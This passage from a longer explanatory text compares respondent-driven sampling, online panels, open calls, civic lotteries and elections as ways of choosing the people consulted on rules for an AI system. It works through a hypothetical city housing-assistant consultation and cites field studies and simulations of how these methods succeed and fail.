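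People with more at stake can even be less central. In the housing example, A, B, C and D have the least at stake and the most recommendations, E and F have one each, and G, who has the most at stake, has none. Those stakes were invented, but a real consultation could easily produce the same pattern, because people often become well known by dealing with other people's housing problems rather than their own.

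Weighting by centrality also counts the same advantage twice. Three people recommend B, so B is easier to find by referral. If the officials then use those recommendations to give B's answers more weight, B benefits from them again.

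## Weighting a referral sample to estimate what a population thinks

Ranking people by centrality gives more weight to those whom others recommend, whereas respondent-driven sampling gives less weight to the answers of well-connected people, because they had more chances to be recruited. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced the method in 1997, and public health researchers have since used it widely to study groups with no sampling frame, such as people who inject drugs. They use it to estimate what share of a whole population has a certain trait, which they cannot do with an ordinary snowball sample that starts from hand-picked seeds.

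### Coupons instead of names

The organisers start with a few participants, called seeds, who are usually people they already know of. Each seed answers the questions, is paid, and gets a few coupons, often three, to pass on to other members of the target population. Anyone who brings in a coupon can take part and then receives coupons too. Participants earn another payment for each person they recruit. Recruitment continues over several waves until the sample reaches a planned size.

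Volz and Heckathorn explain in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling* that each coupon has a unique serial number, so the organisers can record who recruited whom. The organisers also ask each participant how many people in the target population they know and could recruit, a number called the participant's degree.

The limit on coupons serves the same purpose as a limit on names in snowball sampling. Coupons also protect privacy, as Gile and Handcock (2009) point out in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*. Participants don't have to give anyone's name to the organisers, so a lodger who is afraid of the landlord can decide whether to contact the city.

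Coupons may also reach people whom recommendations miss. A tenant who would never think to recommend G to the city might know G from work and give G a coupon.

Paying participants can attract people who don't belong to the group being studied. Goel and Salganik (2009) note that people who do not use drugs commonly try to join studies of drug injectors to earn the money. A city that paid lodgers to take part would have to check that each recruit was a lodger, which is difficult when the lodger has no contract.

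### Dividing by degree

Heckathorn's original article made strong assumptions under which the raw sample would represent the population. Volz and Heckathorn later proposed a simple estimator that weights each answer by one over the person's degree:

estimated share = Σ(yᵢ/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dᵢ).

Here yᵢ is 1 if participant i holds the opinion in question and 0 otherwise, dᵢ is the participant's degree, and both sums run over everyone in the sample.

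Suppose ten people who rent their homes take part in the housing consultation. Six are union tenants with 12 contacts each, and four are lodgers with 3 contacts each. Lodgers make up 40% of the sample, but their estimated share of the population is

(4 × 1/3) / (4 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/12) = 1.333 / 1.833, or about 73%.

The weights can also reverse a majority. If five of the tenants and one of the lodgers want the assistant to suggest withholding rent over a broken boiler, 60% of the sample supports the rule. The weighted figure is (5/12 + 1/3) / 1.833, or about 41%. The sample is so small that each lodger carries 18% of the total weight, so the estimate would move by 18 points if one of them changed their mind.

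The justification comes from the mathematics of random walks. A walker moves through a network by repeatedly choosing one of the current person's contacts at random. Let dᵢ be person i's degree, meaning their number of contacts, and let D be the sum of everyone's degrees. Suppose the chance that the walker is at person i is dᵢ/D. The chance that the walker is there and then moves to a particular contact is dᵢ/D × 1/dᵢ = 1/D. The walker can reach person j from any of their dⱼ contacts, so the chance that the walker is at person j after the move is dⱼ × 1/D = dⱼ/D. The chances therefore stay the same from one step to the next.

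Suppose recruitment works like a random walk, with each person referring one randomly chosen contact. If the network is connected and contains at least one triangle of people who all know each other, each person's chance of being recruited at a given step approaches a value proportional to their number of contacts, wherever the walk starts. A tenant with 12 contacts is then four times as likely to enter the sample as a lodger with 3. Dividing the weight of each person's answer by their number of contacts corrects for this difference.

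The starting point can affect where the walk is for some time. In the housing network, if every recommendation counts as a link that runs both ways, the landlords' side (C and F) has 3 of the 12 link ends, so in the long run the walker is there a quarter of the time. A walk that starts with F still has a two-thirds chance of being on the landlords' side after three steps.

Volz and Heckathorn applied the estimator to a survey of 264 jazz musicians in New York City. Union members made up 39.9% of the sample, but the weighted estimate was 23.8%. The weights made little difference for most other traits. Men, for example, made up 73.7% of the sample, and the weighted estimate was 72.0%.

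### When the assumptions fail

The estimator assumes that the network is connected, that ties are mutual, that people accurately report how many contacts they have in the network, and that they choose recruits at random from those contacts. It also assumes that the referral chains are long enough for the sample's makeup not to depend on the choice of seeds, and that the sample is a small part of the population.

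Suppose the network is not connected because no lodger in the city knows any union tenant. The number of people recruited from each group then depends on how many seeds the officials choose from it and how far each chain gets, so the 73% in the earlier example could not be used to estimate what the population thinks. Gile and Handcock recommend sampling such groups separately or not using the method.

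Mutual ties matter because participants report whom they could recruit, while their chance of joining depends on who could recruit them. G might know B from a union leaflet and count B as a contact, though B has never heard of G. G would then report a degree of 1 but have no chance of receiving a coupon.

Errors in reported degree cancel out if everyone exaggerates by the same factor, but not if one group exaggerates more. If each lodger reports 6 contacts instead of 3, the estimated share of lodgers falls from 73% to 57%. Anyone who reports too few contacts also gets too much weight. If one tenant claims to know only 1 person instead of 12, that tenant gets 36% of the total weight, and the lodgers' estimated share falls from 73% to 48%. Organisers should therefore avoid explaining the weighting to participants before they answer.

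Participants may also favour some contacts over others when they hand out coupons. Suppose lodgers make up two-thirds of the renters. Each lodger knows three tenants and no other lodgers, while half of each tenant's 12 contacts are lodgers. If tenants are twice as likely to give a coupon to any particular lodger as to any particular tenant, about 40% of the sample will be lodgers, and their estimated share of the renters will be 73% instead of the true 67%. Volz and Heckathorn argue that favouritism is harmless when it is unrelated to both degree and the trait under study. But in a consultation on evictions, people may well pass coupons to friends with strong opinions on the subject.

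Weighting by degree works only if the sample is small relative to the population. If the ten renters were the entire population, the true share of lodgers would be 40%, and weighting would make the estimate wrong, because popular people are no more likely than others to be included when everybody takes part.

### Simulations with known answers

Gile and Handcock tested the estimator on simulated networks of 1,000 people, a fifth of whom had an infection. They drew samples of 500 and compared each estimate with the true share. When they chose the seeds without regard to infection, the estimates showed no appreciable bias. When all the seeds were infected, the estimates were too high, and the bias was larger with 20 seeds and four waves than with 6 seeds and six waves. Longer chains reduce this bias, but more seeds let organisers cover more parts of the population.

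When the network had more homophily, the tendency of people to be linked to others like themselves, the variance of the estimates was 3.5 times as high even with unbiased seeds, and biased seeds distorted the estimates more. Gile and Handcock also tried dropping the early waves, a standard remedy in other uses of random walks. Dropping the seeds and the first wave almost removed the bias, but also dropping the second wave created a bias in the opposite direction. The people in the discarded waves had already taken part, so later participants could not recruit them again.

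Large samples caused errors when infected people had more contacts than others. In the most extreme case, where infected people had three times as many contacts and the sample covered 95% of the population, every estimate was less than half the true value. Gile and Handcock thought this error could be corrected, since its source is known.

An estimator can be right on average and still be far off in any one survey. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, measured this risk on 85 real networks: one of social, sexual and drug ties among people at high risk of HIV in Colorado Springs, and 84 of friendships in US schools. They simulated 10,000 surveys on each network, under conditions that met the theory's assumptions exactly. Each survey started with ten seeds, and each person could recruit up to three others until the sample reached 500.

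The average bias was almost zero, but the estimates varied widely. Goel and Salganik measured this with the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same sample size. With a design effect of 10, a referral sample of 500 is only as precise as a random sample of 50.

| Median result | Colorado Springs | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 11.0 | 5.9 |
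| 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value | 52% | 62% |
| Typical error with weights | 3.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Typical error without weights | 4.1 points | 2.5 points |

Researchers had been planning for much smaller design effects. Goel and Salganik cite a review of 91 studies, more than half of which assumed a design effect below 1.5 and none of which assumed 2.5 or more. *An empirical examination of respondent driven sampling design effects*, which used data from nine field studies in six countries, also warned that doubling the size of a random sample might not be enough.

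In most cases the weights barely improved accuracy, because most traits had little connection with how many people someone knew. The weights helped considerably with unemployment, drug dealing and sex work in Colorado Springs, where these traits did have such a connection. The housing consultation could resemble these cases if lodgers know fewer renters than union members do and also want different things from the assistant.

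Goel and Salganik argued that real surveys were unlikely to do better than their simulations, since real recruitment is messier. But this may be too pessimistic in one respect, because their simulations let the same person join more than once, as the theory assumes, and real studies usually forbid that. Gile and Handcock compared the two rules and found that estimates varied far more when repeats were allowed. The difference could be large in the schools, where the median network had 753 students, so a sample of 500 different people would have included two-thirds of them.

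The misleading confidence intervals have a separate cause. The usual procedure resamples the survey's data many times to see how much the estimate varies. According to *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects* (2015), this procedure treats recruitment as a single chain, although real participants often recruit several people each, so an unusual early recruit can influence many later branches. The paper also argues mathematically that the calculated intervals can shrink faster than the true uncertainty as the sample grows, and it uses this result to reinterpret Goel and Salganik's simulations. A larger survey can therefore overstate its precision more than a smaller one.

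### A field test in Uganda

Simulated participants always accept a coupon and report their degree correctly. McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, tested the method on real people whose characteristics they already knew. Their target population was 2,402 male heads of household in 25 villages in rural Uganda, all covered by a yearly census. They began with ten seeds, gave out three coupons at a time, and paid participants in soap, salt or school books worth about one US dollar. They recruited 927 men in 54 days.

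The raw sample resembled the population in most respects, but it included too few younger men and too few members of the wealthiest group. Weighting brought only 31–37% of the estimates closer to the truth than the raw figures, depending on the estimator and the sample size. Only 50–74% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

These villagers were unusually easy to reach, since they had no reason to hide and at least 73% of them belonged to a single network. Even so, recruiters had listed only 30% of their recruits as contacts at the first interview. Either many ties were not mutual or people had trouble listing the people they knew. McCreesh and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat respondent-driven sampling as a form of convenience sampling, though possibly a better one than the alternatives.

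A follow-up paper, *Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013), explained some of the gaps. McCreesh, Copas and colleagues asked returning recruiters whom they had offered coupons. Recruiters reported offering coupons to 33% of the men aged 50 or over, but to only 1 of the 47 men under 20. Earlier interviews suggested a reason. The census counted young men who lived alone as heads of household, but neighbours often did not if the men were unmarried or had no children.

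The housing officials could easily run into the same problem. If they ask tenants to pass coupons to "other people who rent", some tenants may not think of lodgers. The instructions would have to say that anyone who pays to live in someone else's home can take part.

Wealthier men were also missing partly because they were less likely to take part when offered a coupon. Among men who had reportedly been offered one, 69% of the top wealth group took part, compared with 85% of the poorest. Soap and salt were probably less attractive to the wealthier men.

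### Correcting for how people recruit

McCreesh and colleagues used the answers about coupons to create a weight that is applied on top of the weighting by degree. For example, if lodgers receive 20% of the coupons but make up 10% of the participants, the analyst counts each lodger's answer twice. In the Uganda data, this reduced the error in the estimates of socioeconomic status by 38%, but it barely improved the estimates of age because the young men had never received coupons. The correction still needs testing elsewhere, because the researchers tested it on the same survey data they had used to devise it, and a third of the recruiters never returned to say whom they had approached.

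A different correction uses what participants say about all their contacts, including those they did not recruit. *Inference from multivariate differential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling data* (Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator of this kind that Lu proposed in 2013. It relies on the number of ties from lodgers to tenants being equal to the number from tenants to lodgers. In the example where tenants favoured lodgers, each lodger knew three tenants and each tenant knew six lodgers. If there are L lodgers and T tenants, then 3L = 6T, so there are twice as many lodgers as tenants. This gives lodgers' correct share of 67%, whoever received the coupons.

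Researchers have also begun to use records of who recruited whom to estimate which contacts people prefer to recruit. Earlier methods could handle only one characteristic at a time, such as whether a contact visited a particular clinic. Reinoso and colleagues' method handles several at once, including numerical ones such as the difference in age between two people. In their simulations, the new estimators did better than the older ones when people both clustered with others like themselves and preferred to recruit certain contacts. They also applied the method to a survey of Venezuelan adults in Santiago, Chile.

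These corrections require much more information from participants. A tenant may be able to estimate how many renters they know but not how many of those are lodgers. Reinoso and colleagues also assume that people report their number of contacts without error, which the Uganda study gives reason to doubt.

### Running and checking a survey

Recruitment can go too fast or stall. In *Burden and characteristics of HIV infection among female sex workers in Kampala*, so many people redeemed their coupons that the researchers cut the number each person could hand out from three to two, and later one. They excluded anyone who had received a coupon from a stranger, because the estimator requires recruiters and recruits to know each other. Another survey in the same city, *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda*, slowed sharply after police arrested activists and men accused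 of homosexuality. The researchers issued 1,706 coupons and got back 455. Lodgers might likewise stop taking part if a rumour spread that landlords were finding out who had gone to the city.

Online recruitment removes the need to travel to an office. Gile and Handcock describe a study by Wejnert and Heckathorn (2008), who used emailed referrals to recruit 159 students from a university of about 13,000. Most of the confidence intervals contained the true values. Goel and Salganik were less impressed. The estimates were generally within five percentage points of the true values, but most of the traits belonged to fewer than 10% of students, and an error of five points is large for a group that makes up 8% of the population. The study also had only one sample, drawn from people who use email all the time.

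Organisers can offer both paper and electronic coupons. *Balancing theory and practice in respondent driven sampling* describes a study of men who have sex with men and travel internationally, which did this and replaced the small cash payments for recruiting with entries in a raffle. In the housing consultation, paper coupons would help lodgers who share a device with their landlord. Electronic coupons would make it easier for one person to join several times under different names.

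To spot problems while the survey is running, the officials could recalculate the estimate after each wave and continue the survey if the estimate is still changing. They could also compare chains that began with different seeds. If estimated support for a rule is 30% in chains from one seed and 70% in chains from another, the two sets of chains have probably stayed in separate parts of the network. Similar estimates would be only weak reassurance, since all the seeds may have come from the same part.

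Gile and Handcock suggest asking participants how they chose whom to give coupons to, and whether those people would have considered them in return. The officials could also ask who had refused a coupon. Lodgers who refused because they feared their landlord would be missing from the sample for a reason directly related to the rules under discussion.

### Why weights cannot restore someone with no contacts

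An isolate has a degree of zero, so their weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined. More fundamentally, nobody can pass a coupon to an isolate, so the sample contains no answer to weight. Giving other lodgers more weight increases the influence of lodgers as a group, but it does not show what the isolated ones think.

Suppose a city has 100 lodgers, of whom 80 know other renters and 20 know none. Half of the connected lodgers and all of the isolated ones want the assistant to send landlords to an adviser before drafting an eviction notice. That is 60% of all lodgers, but even a perfect survey of the connected ones would give 50%, and more coupons or longer referral chains would not correct the error.

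Volz and Heckathorn accept that the results apply only to the largest connected part of the network, which they consider a minor limitation in most cases. They point out that if people form ties at random and have five on average, this part contains 99% of the population. But people do not form ties at random. Someone who works nights and rents a room informally may know few other renters for the same reasons they are at risk of eviction.

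If the officials found G some other way, they could make G a seed and get G's answers, but they still could not use the estimator to work out how many others G represents. Reporting G's views separately would be more honest than inventing a weight for them.

### What an AI consultation would need

No published project appears to have used respondent-driven sampling to draw up rules for an AI system. Reinoso and colleagues list recent uses of the method, including studies of abortion among refugees, drug use among homeless people and political participation among immigrants. The last is probably the closest to a consultation about values, since it also concerns people whom official lists often miss.

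Members of the target population would have to know one another as members. That is plausible for lodgers in a city or workers whose shifts an AI system assigns, but much less so for all the users of a general chatbot, who may not know which of their acquaintances use it. They would have to guess how many other users they know, and the weights would depend on those guesses.

The officials would also have to ask everyone the same questions to calculate what share supports a rule. They would need to draft the possible rules before the survey, perhaps after interviewing a smaller group. To estimate support to within five percentage points, a simple random sample needs about 385 people. A referral sample with a design effect of 10 would need nearly 4,000, which may be more than the number of lodgers in the city.

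Landlords and lodgers would probably need separate surveys, because few people in either group would pass coupons to the other. If 80% of lodgers and 20% of landlords support a rule, and there are three lodgers for every landlord, overall support is 65%. The officials would need another source for that ratio. They might prefer to publish the two figures separately, since lodgers have a larger stake and the officials may want to give them more weight.

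A city with a small budget could still recruit people with coupons without calculating percentages. If it wants to know what lodgers fear the assistant might tell their landlords, 30 lodgers recruited through other lodgers could explain those fears well, and officials would not have to claim that the 30 speak for everyone.

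## Selecting from panels, quotas and lotteries

Snowball sampling and respondent-driven sampling can reach G only through someone who knows G. Organisers can avoid relying on such connections by hiring people, using a survey company's panel, inviting anyone to comment, drawing names by lot, or holding an election. But each method limits who can be selected in a different way.

### Hired annotators

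The people with the most direct influence on a chatbot are often the paid annotators who compare its answers during training. Conitzer and colleagues list several sources of annotators, including websites for paid online tasks, contracting firms such as Scale AI and Lionbridge, and sites that researchers built for a single project. Only people who have signed up for this kind of work can be selected.

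Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that a small group of contractors supplies the comparisons under instructions from an even smaller group of the developer's employees. They add that an outsider with enough money could influence the result by bribing the contractors.

Hiring makes more sense when the rules are already settled. The city could pay annotators to check whether the housing assistant gives the correct notice period for an eviction. But it would have no particular reason to consult them on how much the assistant should help a landlord with that eviction, unless it hired them because they were tenants, lodgers or landlords.

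### Online panels with quotas

Survey companies keep panels of people who have agreed to answer questions, usually for money. An organiser can set quotas, such as equal numbers of men and women, and the company recruits until it has filled them. The result may resemble the population, but it is still a non-probability sample because people choose whether to join the panel, and those who do not join cannot be selected.

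Two early AI consultations worked this way. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to help write a constitution for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults took part. The researchers recruited them through the survey company PureSpectrum and matched them to the population on age, gender, income and geography. They could match only on traits that the company tracked, which did not include race. The simulations by Kirk and colleagues with all-white groups suggest that this gap may have mattered.

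The researchers also used screening questions to exclude anyone who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. Pilots without this filter had produced poor data, even after the researchers tried to explain the subject to participants. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But if awareness of ChatGPT is any guide, the filter could have excluded a large minority of adults, and an AI system can affect people who have never heard of the technology. "Roughly representative", the phrase in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), therefore describes the sample better than "representative".

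Participants proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals using Polis, an online discussion tool that groups people by how they vote. To protect smaller groups, the researchers ranked each rule by multiplying together the shares of each group that agreed with it. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and the other contains 20%. A rule supported by 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one has 82% support overall, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. It ranks below a rule with 60% support in both groups, which scores 0.36. But the software found only two groups among the 1,002 participants. This calculation would not have protected lodgers if they had been missing from the sample or too few to form their own group.

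Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman used another company, Prolific, to recruit a sample of 500 Americans that matched the population on age, sex and political affiliation. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered to them in one of three situations, including a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. The researchers ranked the values by applying PageRank to these judgements instead of to recommendations of people.

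One value came from a woman who had considered an abortion. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, although the researchers had not singled her out as an expert. This is an attractive feature of the method, but it works only if the sample includes someone with the relevant experience. Abortion is a common enough experience for 500 people to include several such women. But if only 1 adult in 1,000 were a lodger without a contract, a random group of 500 adults would have a 61% chance of containing none.

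Klingefjord and colleagues also found that 89% of participants thought the final result was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. This is good evidence that people accepted the process after taking part, but it cannot show whether people outside the sample would.

### OpenAI's worldwide survey

OpenAI has asked the public about the contents of its Model Spec, a published document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, as a step towards much broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of just over 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan.

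OpenAI gives no details of the recruitment channel. Participants had to be able to read English, although they could write their reasons in their own language. OpenAI acknowledges that this and other criteria introduced selection bias. In Japan or Chile, people who read English well enough to compare chatbot answers probably differ from their neighbours in education, age and work. The samples outside the United States were also small, with an average of about 37 participants in each of the other 18 countries.

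Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI then used a model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in subjects such as politics, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's staff chose the prompts and decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt. A participant whose main concern was missing from the prompts would have had little opportunity to raise it. The participants never voted on the final changes, so OpenAI may have misinterpreted their answers.

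### Open calls

Anyone can respond to an open call, but they need to hear about it, understand the questions and have time to answer. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined government consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia received 510 written submissions and published 447 of them, while the United States received 326 and Colombia received 73.

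The table shows who sent the published submissions in Australia and the United States.

| Respondents | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 | 241 |
| Firms | 106 | 30 |
| Universities, research institutes and think tanks | 66 | 25 |
| Charities and other non-profits | 65 | 17 |
| Business associations | 30 | 9 |
| Government bodies | 5 | 0 |
| Other | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 447 | 326 |

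Colombia instead recorded respondents mostly by the sector they worked in. Of the 73 respondents, 42 came from academia, 18 from the private sector, 8 from public bodies and only 3 from civil society organisations.

The way each government ran its call helps explain these numbers. Colombia's was open from 29 January to 6 February 2024. The ministry announced it on social media only five days before it closed, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft policy. The ministry published the final version six days after the deadline. The US notice had 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, all about AI models that anyone can download.

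Australia gave people two months to respond and held an online town hall and 11 roundtables, with a total attendance of 549. During the consultation, an official inquiry published its report on Robodebt, a scheme that had used automated calculations to claim money unlawfully from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more willing to respond. Who responds to an open call can therefore depend on what is in the news at the time.

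They conclude that the US respondents were insiders rather than members of the general public. This may be right, but their figures cannot establish it. Almost three-quarters of the US submissions came from individuals, and 81 of those 241 people were anonymous. Some may have worked for AI companies, and others may have had no connection with the industry.

An open call is also easy for an organized group to dominate, because officials can't be sure who is responding. If the city published a web form about the housing assistant, C could ask every member of the landlords' association to send in the same objection. Learning about the objection would be useful to the officials, but they should not treat the number of copies as a measure of public support.

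Developers use open calls too. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final version. OpenAI also draws on feedback forms, public critiques and "democratic inputs". Anyone may send in a criticism, but they must have time to read the document and know that it exists, which a lodger evicted on a chatbot's advice may not.

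### How a civic lottery works

A civic lottery selects people at random, usually with adjustments so the group resembles the population. Governments often use one to choose a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. In Ireland, two such assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organisers send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people. Typically only 2–5% accept, and they form a pool of volunteers from which a computer program, called a selection algorithm, draws the final panel. Some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others, so a panel drawn simply at random from the pool would over-represent them.

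Organisers therefore set a minimum and a maximum for each trait, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. They often set quotas for gender, age and education, and can add traits that matter for the subject. In the housing consultation, an obvious one to add would be whether someone rents, owns or lets a home.

Suppose the city wants a panel of two people, one younger and one older, with one a tenant and the other a landlord. Six people volunteer: a younger tenant, an older landlord, two older tenants and two younger landlords. Only five pairs meet the quotas. The younger tenant can sit with the older landlord, or either older tenant can sit with either younger landlord.

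If each of the five valid pairs were equally likely, the younger tenant and the older landlord would each have a 1/5 chance of selection, while the other four people would each have a 2/5 chance. The organisers can give everyone a 1/3 chance by choosing the younger tenant and the older landlord together a third of the time, and each of the other four pairs a sixth of the time.

LEXIMIN, an algorithm developed by Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, selects panels for real assemblies. It finds the lottery over possible panels that makes the lowest chance of selection for anyone in the pool as high as possible. If several lotteries tie, it raises the second-lowest chance, and so on. A real pool has too many panels that meet the quotas to list, so the program starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then adds the panel that would improve fairness most and repeats the process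 until no further panel would help.

The researchers compared LEXIMIN with an older program that picked people one at a time, using data from ten assemblies in Europe and North America. In nine of the ten, the older program gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The older program gave at least one person in that pool a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of an equal chance. Quotas usually make equal chances impossible, because organisers must select people from under-represented groups more often.

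A lottery can also be easy for the public to check. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers numbered 1,000 possible panels from 000 to 999 and drew the three digits with lottery machines. Volunteers could work out their chance of being selected by looking up how many of the panels included them.

### Equal chances among whom?

LEXIMIN makes chances as equal as possible among the volunteers, not among everyone in the population. Suppose the city invites 1,000 tenants and 1,000 homeowners to join a panel of 14, and 20 tenants and 50 homeowners accept. If there is no quota for housing, giving all 70 volunteers the same 20% chance selects 4 tenants and 10 homeowners on average, which over-represents homeowners even though it is fair to the volunteers.

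Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, tried to equalise the whole path from population to panel. If qᵢ is the chance that person i accepts an invitation, their algorithm aims to select each volunteer for a panel of k people with probability

k × (1/qᵢ) / Σ(1/qⱼ),

where the sum runs over everyone in the pool. In the example, tenants accept 2% of the time and homeowners 5%, so the values of 1/q are 50 and 20. They add up to 20 × 50 + 50 × 20 = 2,000. A tenant in the pool gets a 14 × 50/2,000 = 35% chance of selection, and a homeowner gets 14%. Multiplying by the chance of accepting gives 0.7% for every invited person, and the panel has an average of seven tenants and seven homeowners.

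People who are less likely to enter the pool get a higher chance of being selected from it for the panel, just as a referral sample is weighted by degree. The organisers have to estimate how likely each person was to enter, as they would have to estimate degree, because they have no information about the individuals who did not accept. The researchers therefore compared the pool with a separate survey of the general population to estimate how likely different kinds of people were to accept.

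The formula also requires everyone to have some chance of accepting. G might never volunteer for fear that the landlord would find out, and then q would be zero. G might also not receive an invitation. If the city writes to registered residents, an unregistered lodger is outside the sampling frame, and if it writes to "the householder", the letter may go to the landlord.

### False claims and narrow lotteries

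Quotas give volunteers a reason to misreport their traits. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that someone who guesses which traits LEXIMIN needs can sometimes raise their chance of selection to 1. Suppose nine younger tenants, two older tenants and one younger landlord volunteer for the same panel of two. The only landlord is younger, so the other member must be an older tenant. Each older tenant therefore has a 1/2 chance, and the younger tenants have none.

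Now suppose one of the older tenants falsely claims to be a landlord. The nine younger tenants can all be paired with this person, so LEXIMIN raises each of their chances to 1/10 by putting the supposed landlord on the panel nine times out of ten. An algorithm that instead keeps the highest chance as low as possible often leaves many volunteers with no chance. The city could ask for proof that someone is a landlord or tenant, but a lodger without a contract would struggle to provide it.

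Another weakness of LEXIMIN is that its lottery may contain very few panels. In the example with six volunteers, three pairs are enough to give everyone a 1/3 chance: the younger tenant with the older landlord, the first older tenant with the first younger landlord, and the second older tenant with the second younger landlord. With only these pairs, the first older tenant could never sit with the second younger landlord, although the quotas allow it.

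de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, developed two alternatives that spread the lottery over many more panels. The simpler one, MaxEntropy, makes every valid panel equally likely, which brings back the unequal chances of 1/5 and 2/5. The other keeps chosen probabilities, such as 1/3 for everyone, and makes the lottery as random as possible within that limit. It would choose the younger tenant and the older landlord a third of the time, and each of the other four pairs a sixth of the time.

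They tested MaxEntropy on data from 86 real lotteries and found that it could handle 78 of them. They also removed one category of quota at a time, such as age, and checked how often the panels met the removed quotas by chance. Their algorithms did better than LEXIMIN and similar programs, mainly because those programs' narrow lotteries sometimes contained no panel that met a removed quota. So if organisers forget to set a quota for some trait, a more random lottery gives the overlooked group a better chance of appearing, provided that some of its members are in the pool.

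### Elected and delegated representatives

Conitzer and colleagues suggest two ways for stakeholders to choose their representatives. One is an election with a proportional voting system. If lodgers make up a tenth of the voters and support the same candidates, they should win about a tenth of the seats. The other is liquid democracy, in which people can pass their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. If E delegates to B and B delegates to D, D speaks for all three.

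Both methods avoid an objection to weighting people by centrality, because the voters have agreed to be represented. Voters can also replace a representative who serves them badly, which they cannot do with someone drawn by lot. But the city would first need a list of people entitled to vote or delegate, so it would face the boundary problem again. If it relied on existing elected bodies, B could speak for the tenants' union and C perhaps for the landlords' association, but neither would have a mandate from G. Elections also favour groups that already know how to organise a campaign.

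### Comparing these methods with referral

Civic lotteries are expensive mainly because of what happens after the draw. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and Collective Decisions* that in-person assemblies often have room for only 100–200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They instead used an AI interviewer, which held more than 90 spoken interviews of about 45 minutes each in two days. This makes interviewing people at length much cheaper, but the participants were Prolific workers, so only people who had joined that site could be interviewed.

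Apart from the cost of an assembly, the entries in the next table are rough judgements.

| Method | Cost | Known inclusion probability | Reach into small groups | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | Moderate | No | Poor, unless hired for that purpose | Low: the employer chooses and instructs them |
| Online panel with quotas | Low to moderate | No | Limited to people who joined the panel | Moderate: campaigns are difficult, but people can misreport traits |
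| Open call | Low | No | Possible, but depends on publicity | Low: organised groups can send many responses |
| Civic lottery | High if the panel meets in person | Partly: organisers must estimate who accepts | Poor by chance alone; better with a quota | High, apart from false claims about traits |
| Elected or delegated representatives | High for a new election, low for existing bodies | No | Depends on who can vote and organise | Moderate: voters can remove representatives, but campaigns can dominate |
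| Snowball sampling | Low | No | Good where members know each other | Low: seeds can favour their friends |
| Respondent-driven sampling | Moderate | Estimated, under strong assumptions | Good in a connected group | Moderate: coupons limit each recruiter |

Of these methods, a lottery is best when organisers need participants whom no faction has picked. Referral works better for finding people from a small group whose members know each other, because a lottery sends nearly all its invitations to people outside the group. Organisers who use a lottery can include more people from a small group by oversampling it or reserving places for it.

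### What a matched panel can still get wrong

Suppose the city recruits an online panel with the right numbers of men and women in every age group. In the city, 40% of adults rent and 60% own their homes, but only 20% of the panel rent. If 80% of renters and 30% of owners want the assistant to suggest withholding rent over a broken boiler, true support is 50%, but support on the panel is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%.

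A panel can also match the population on each trait separately but miss combinations of traits. For example, a panel of two young men and two older women is half women and half young but has no young women. Organisers could set a quota for every combination, but *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of traits. Five traits with three categories each give 15 separate quotas but 243 combinations, more than the number of places on most panels.

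Even when a panel has the right number of renters, they may not resemble renters outside it. People who join survey panels have internet access and some spare time. A tenant who works two jobs may have neither, and may also be less able to cope with an eviction. Matching on age, sex or housing corrects the result only if panel members in each category hold much the same views as everyone else in that category.

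A panel that exactly matched the city's adult population would still give every person the same say. If lodgers without contracts were 1% of adults, a panel of 100 would include one, and the 99 other members, who were less likely to lose a home, could outvote that lodger on evictions. Whether that is fair depends on whether everyone should have an equal say or, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, a say in proportion to their stake in the decision.

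## Who is missed when selection runs through networks

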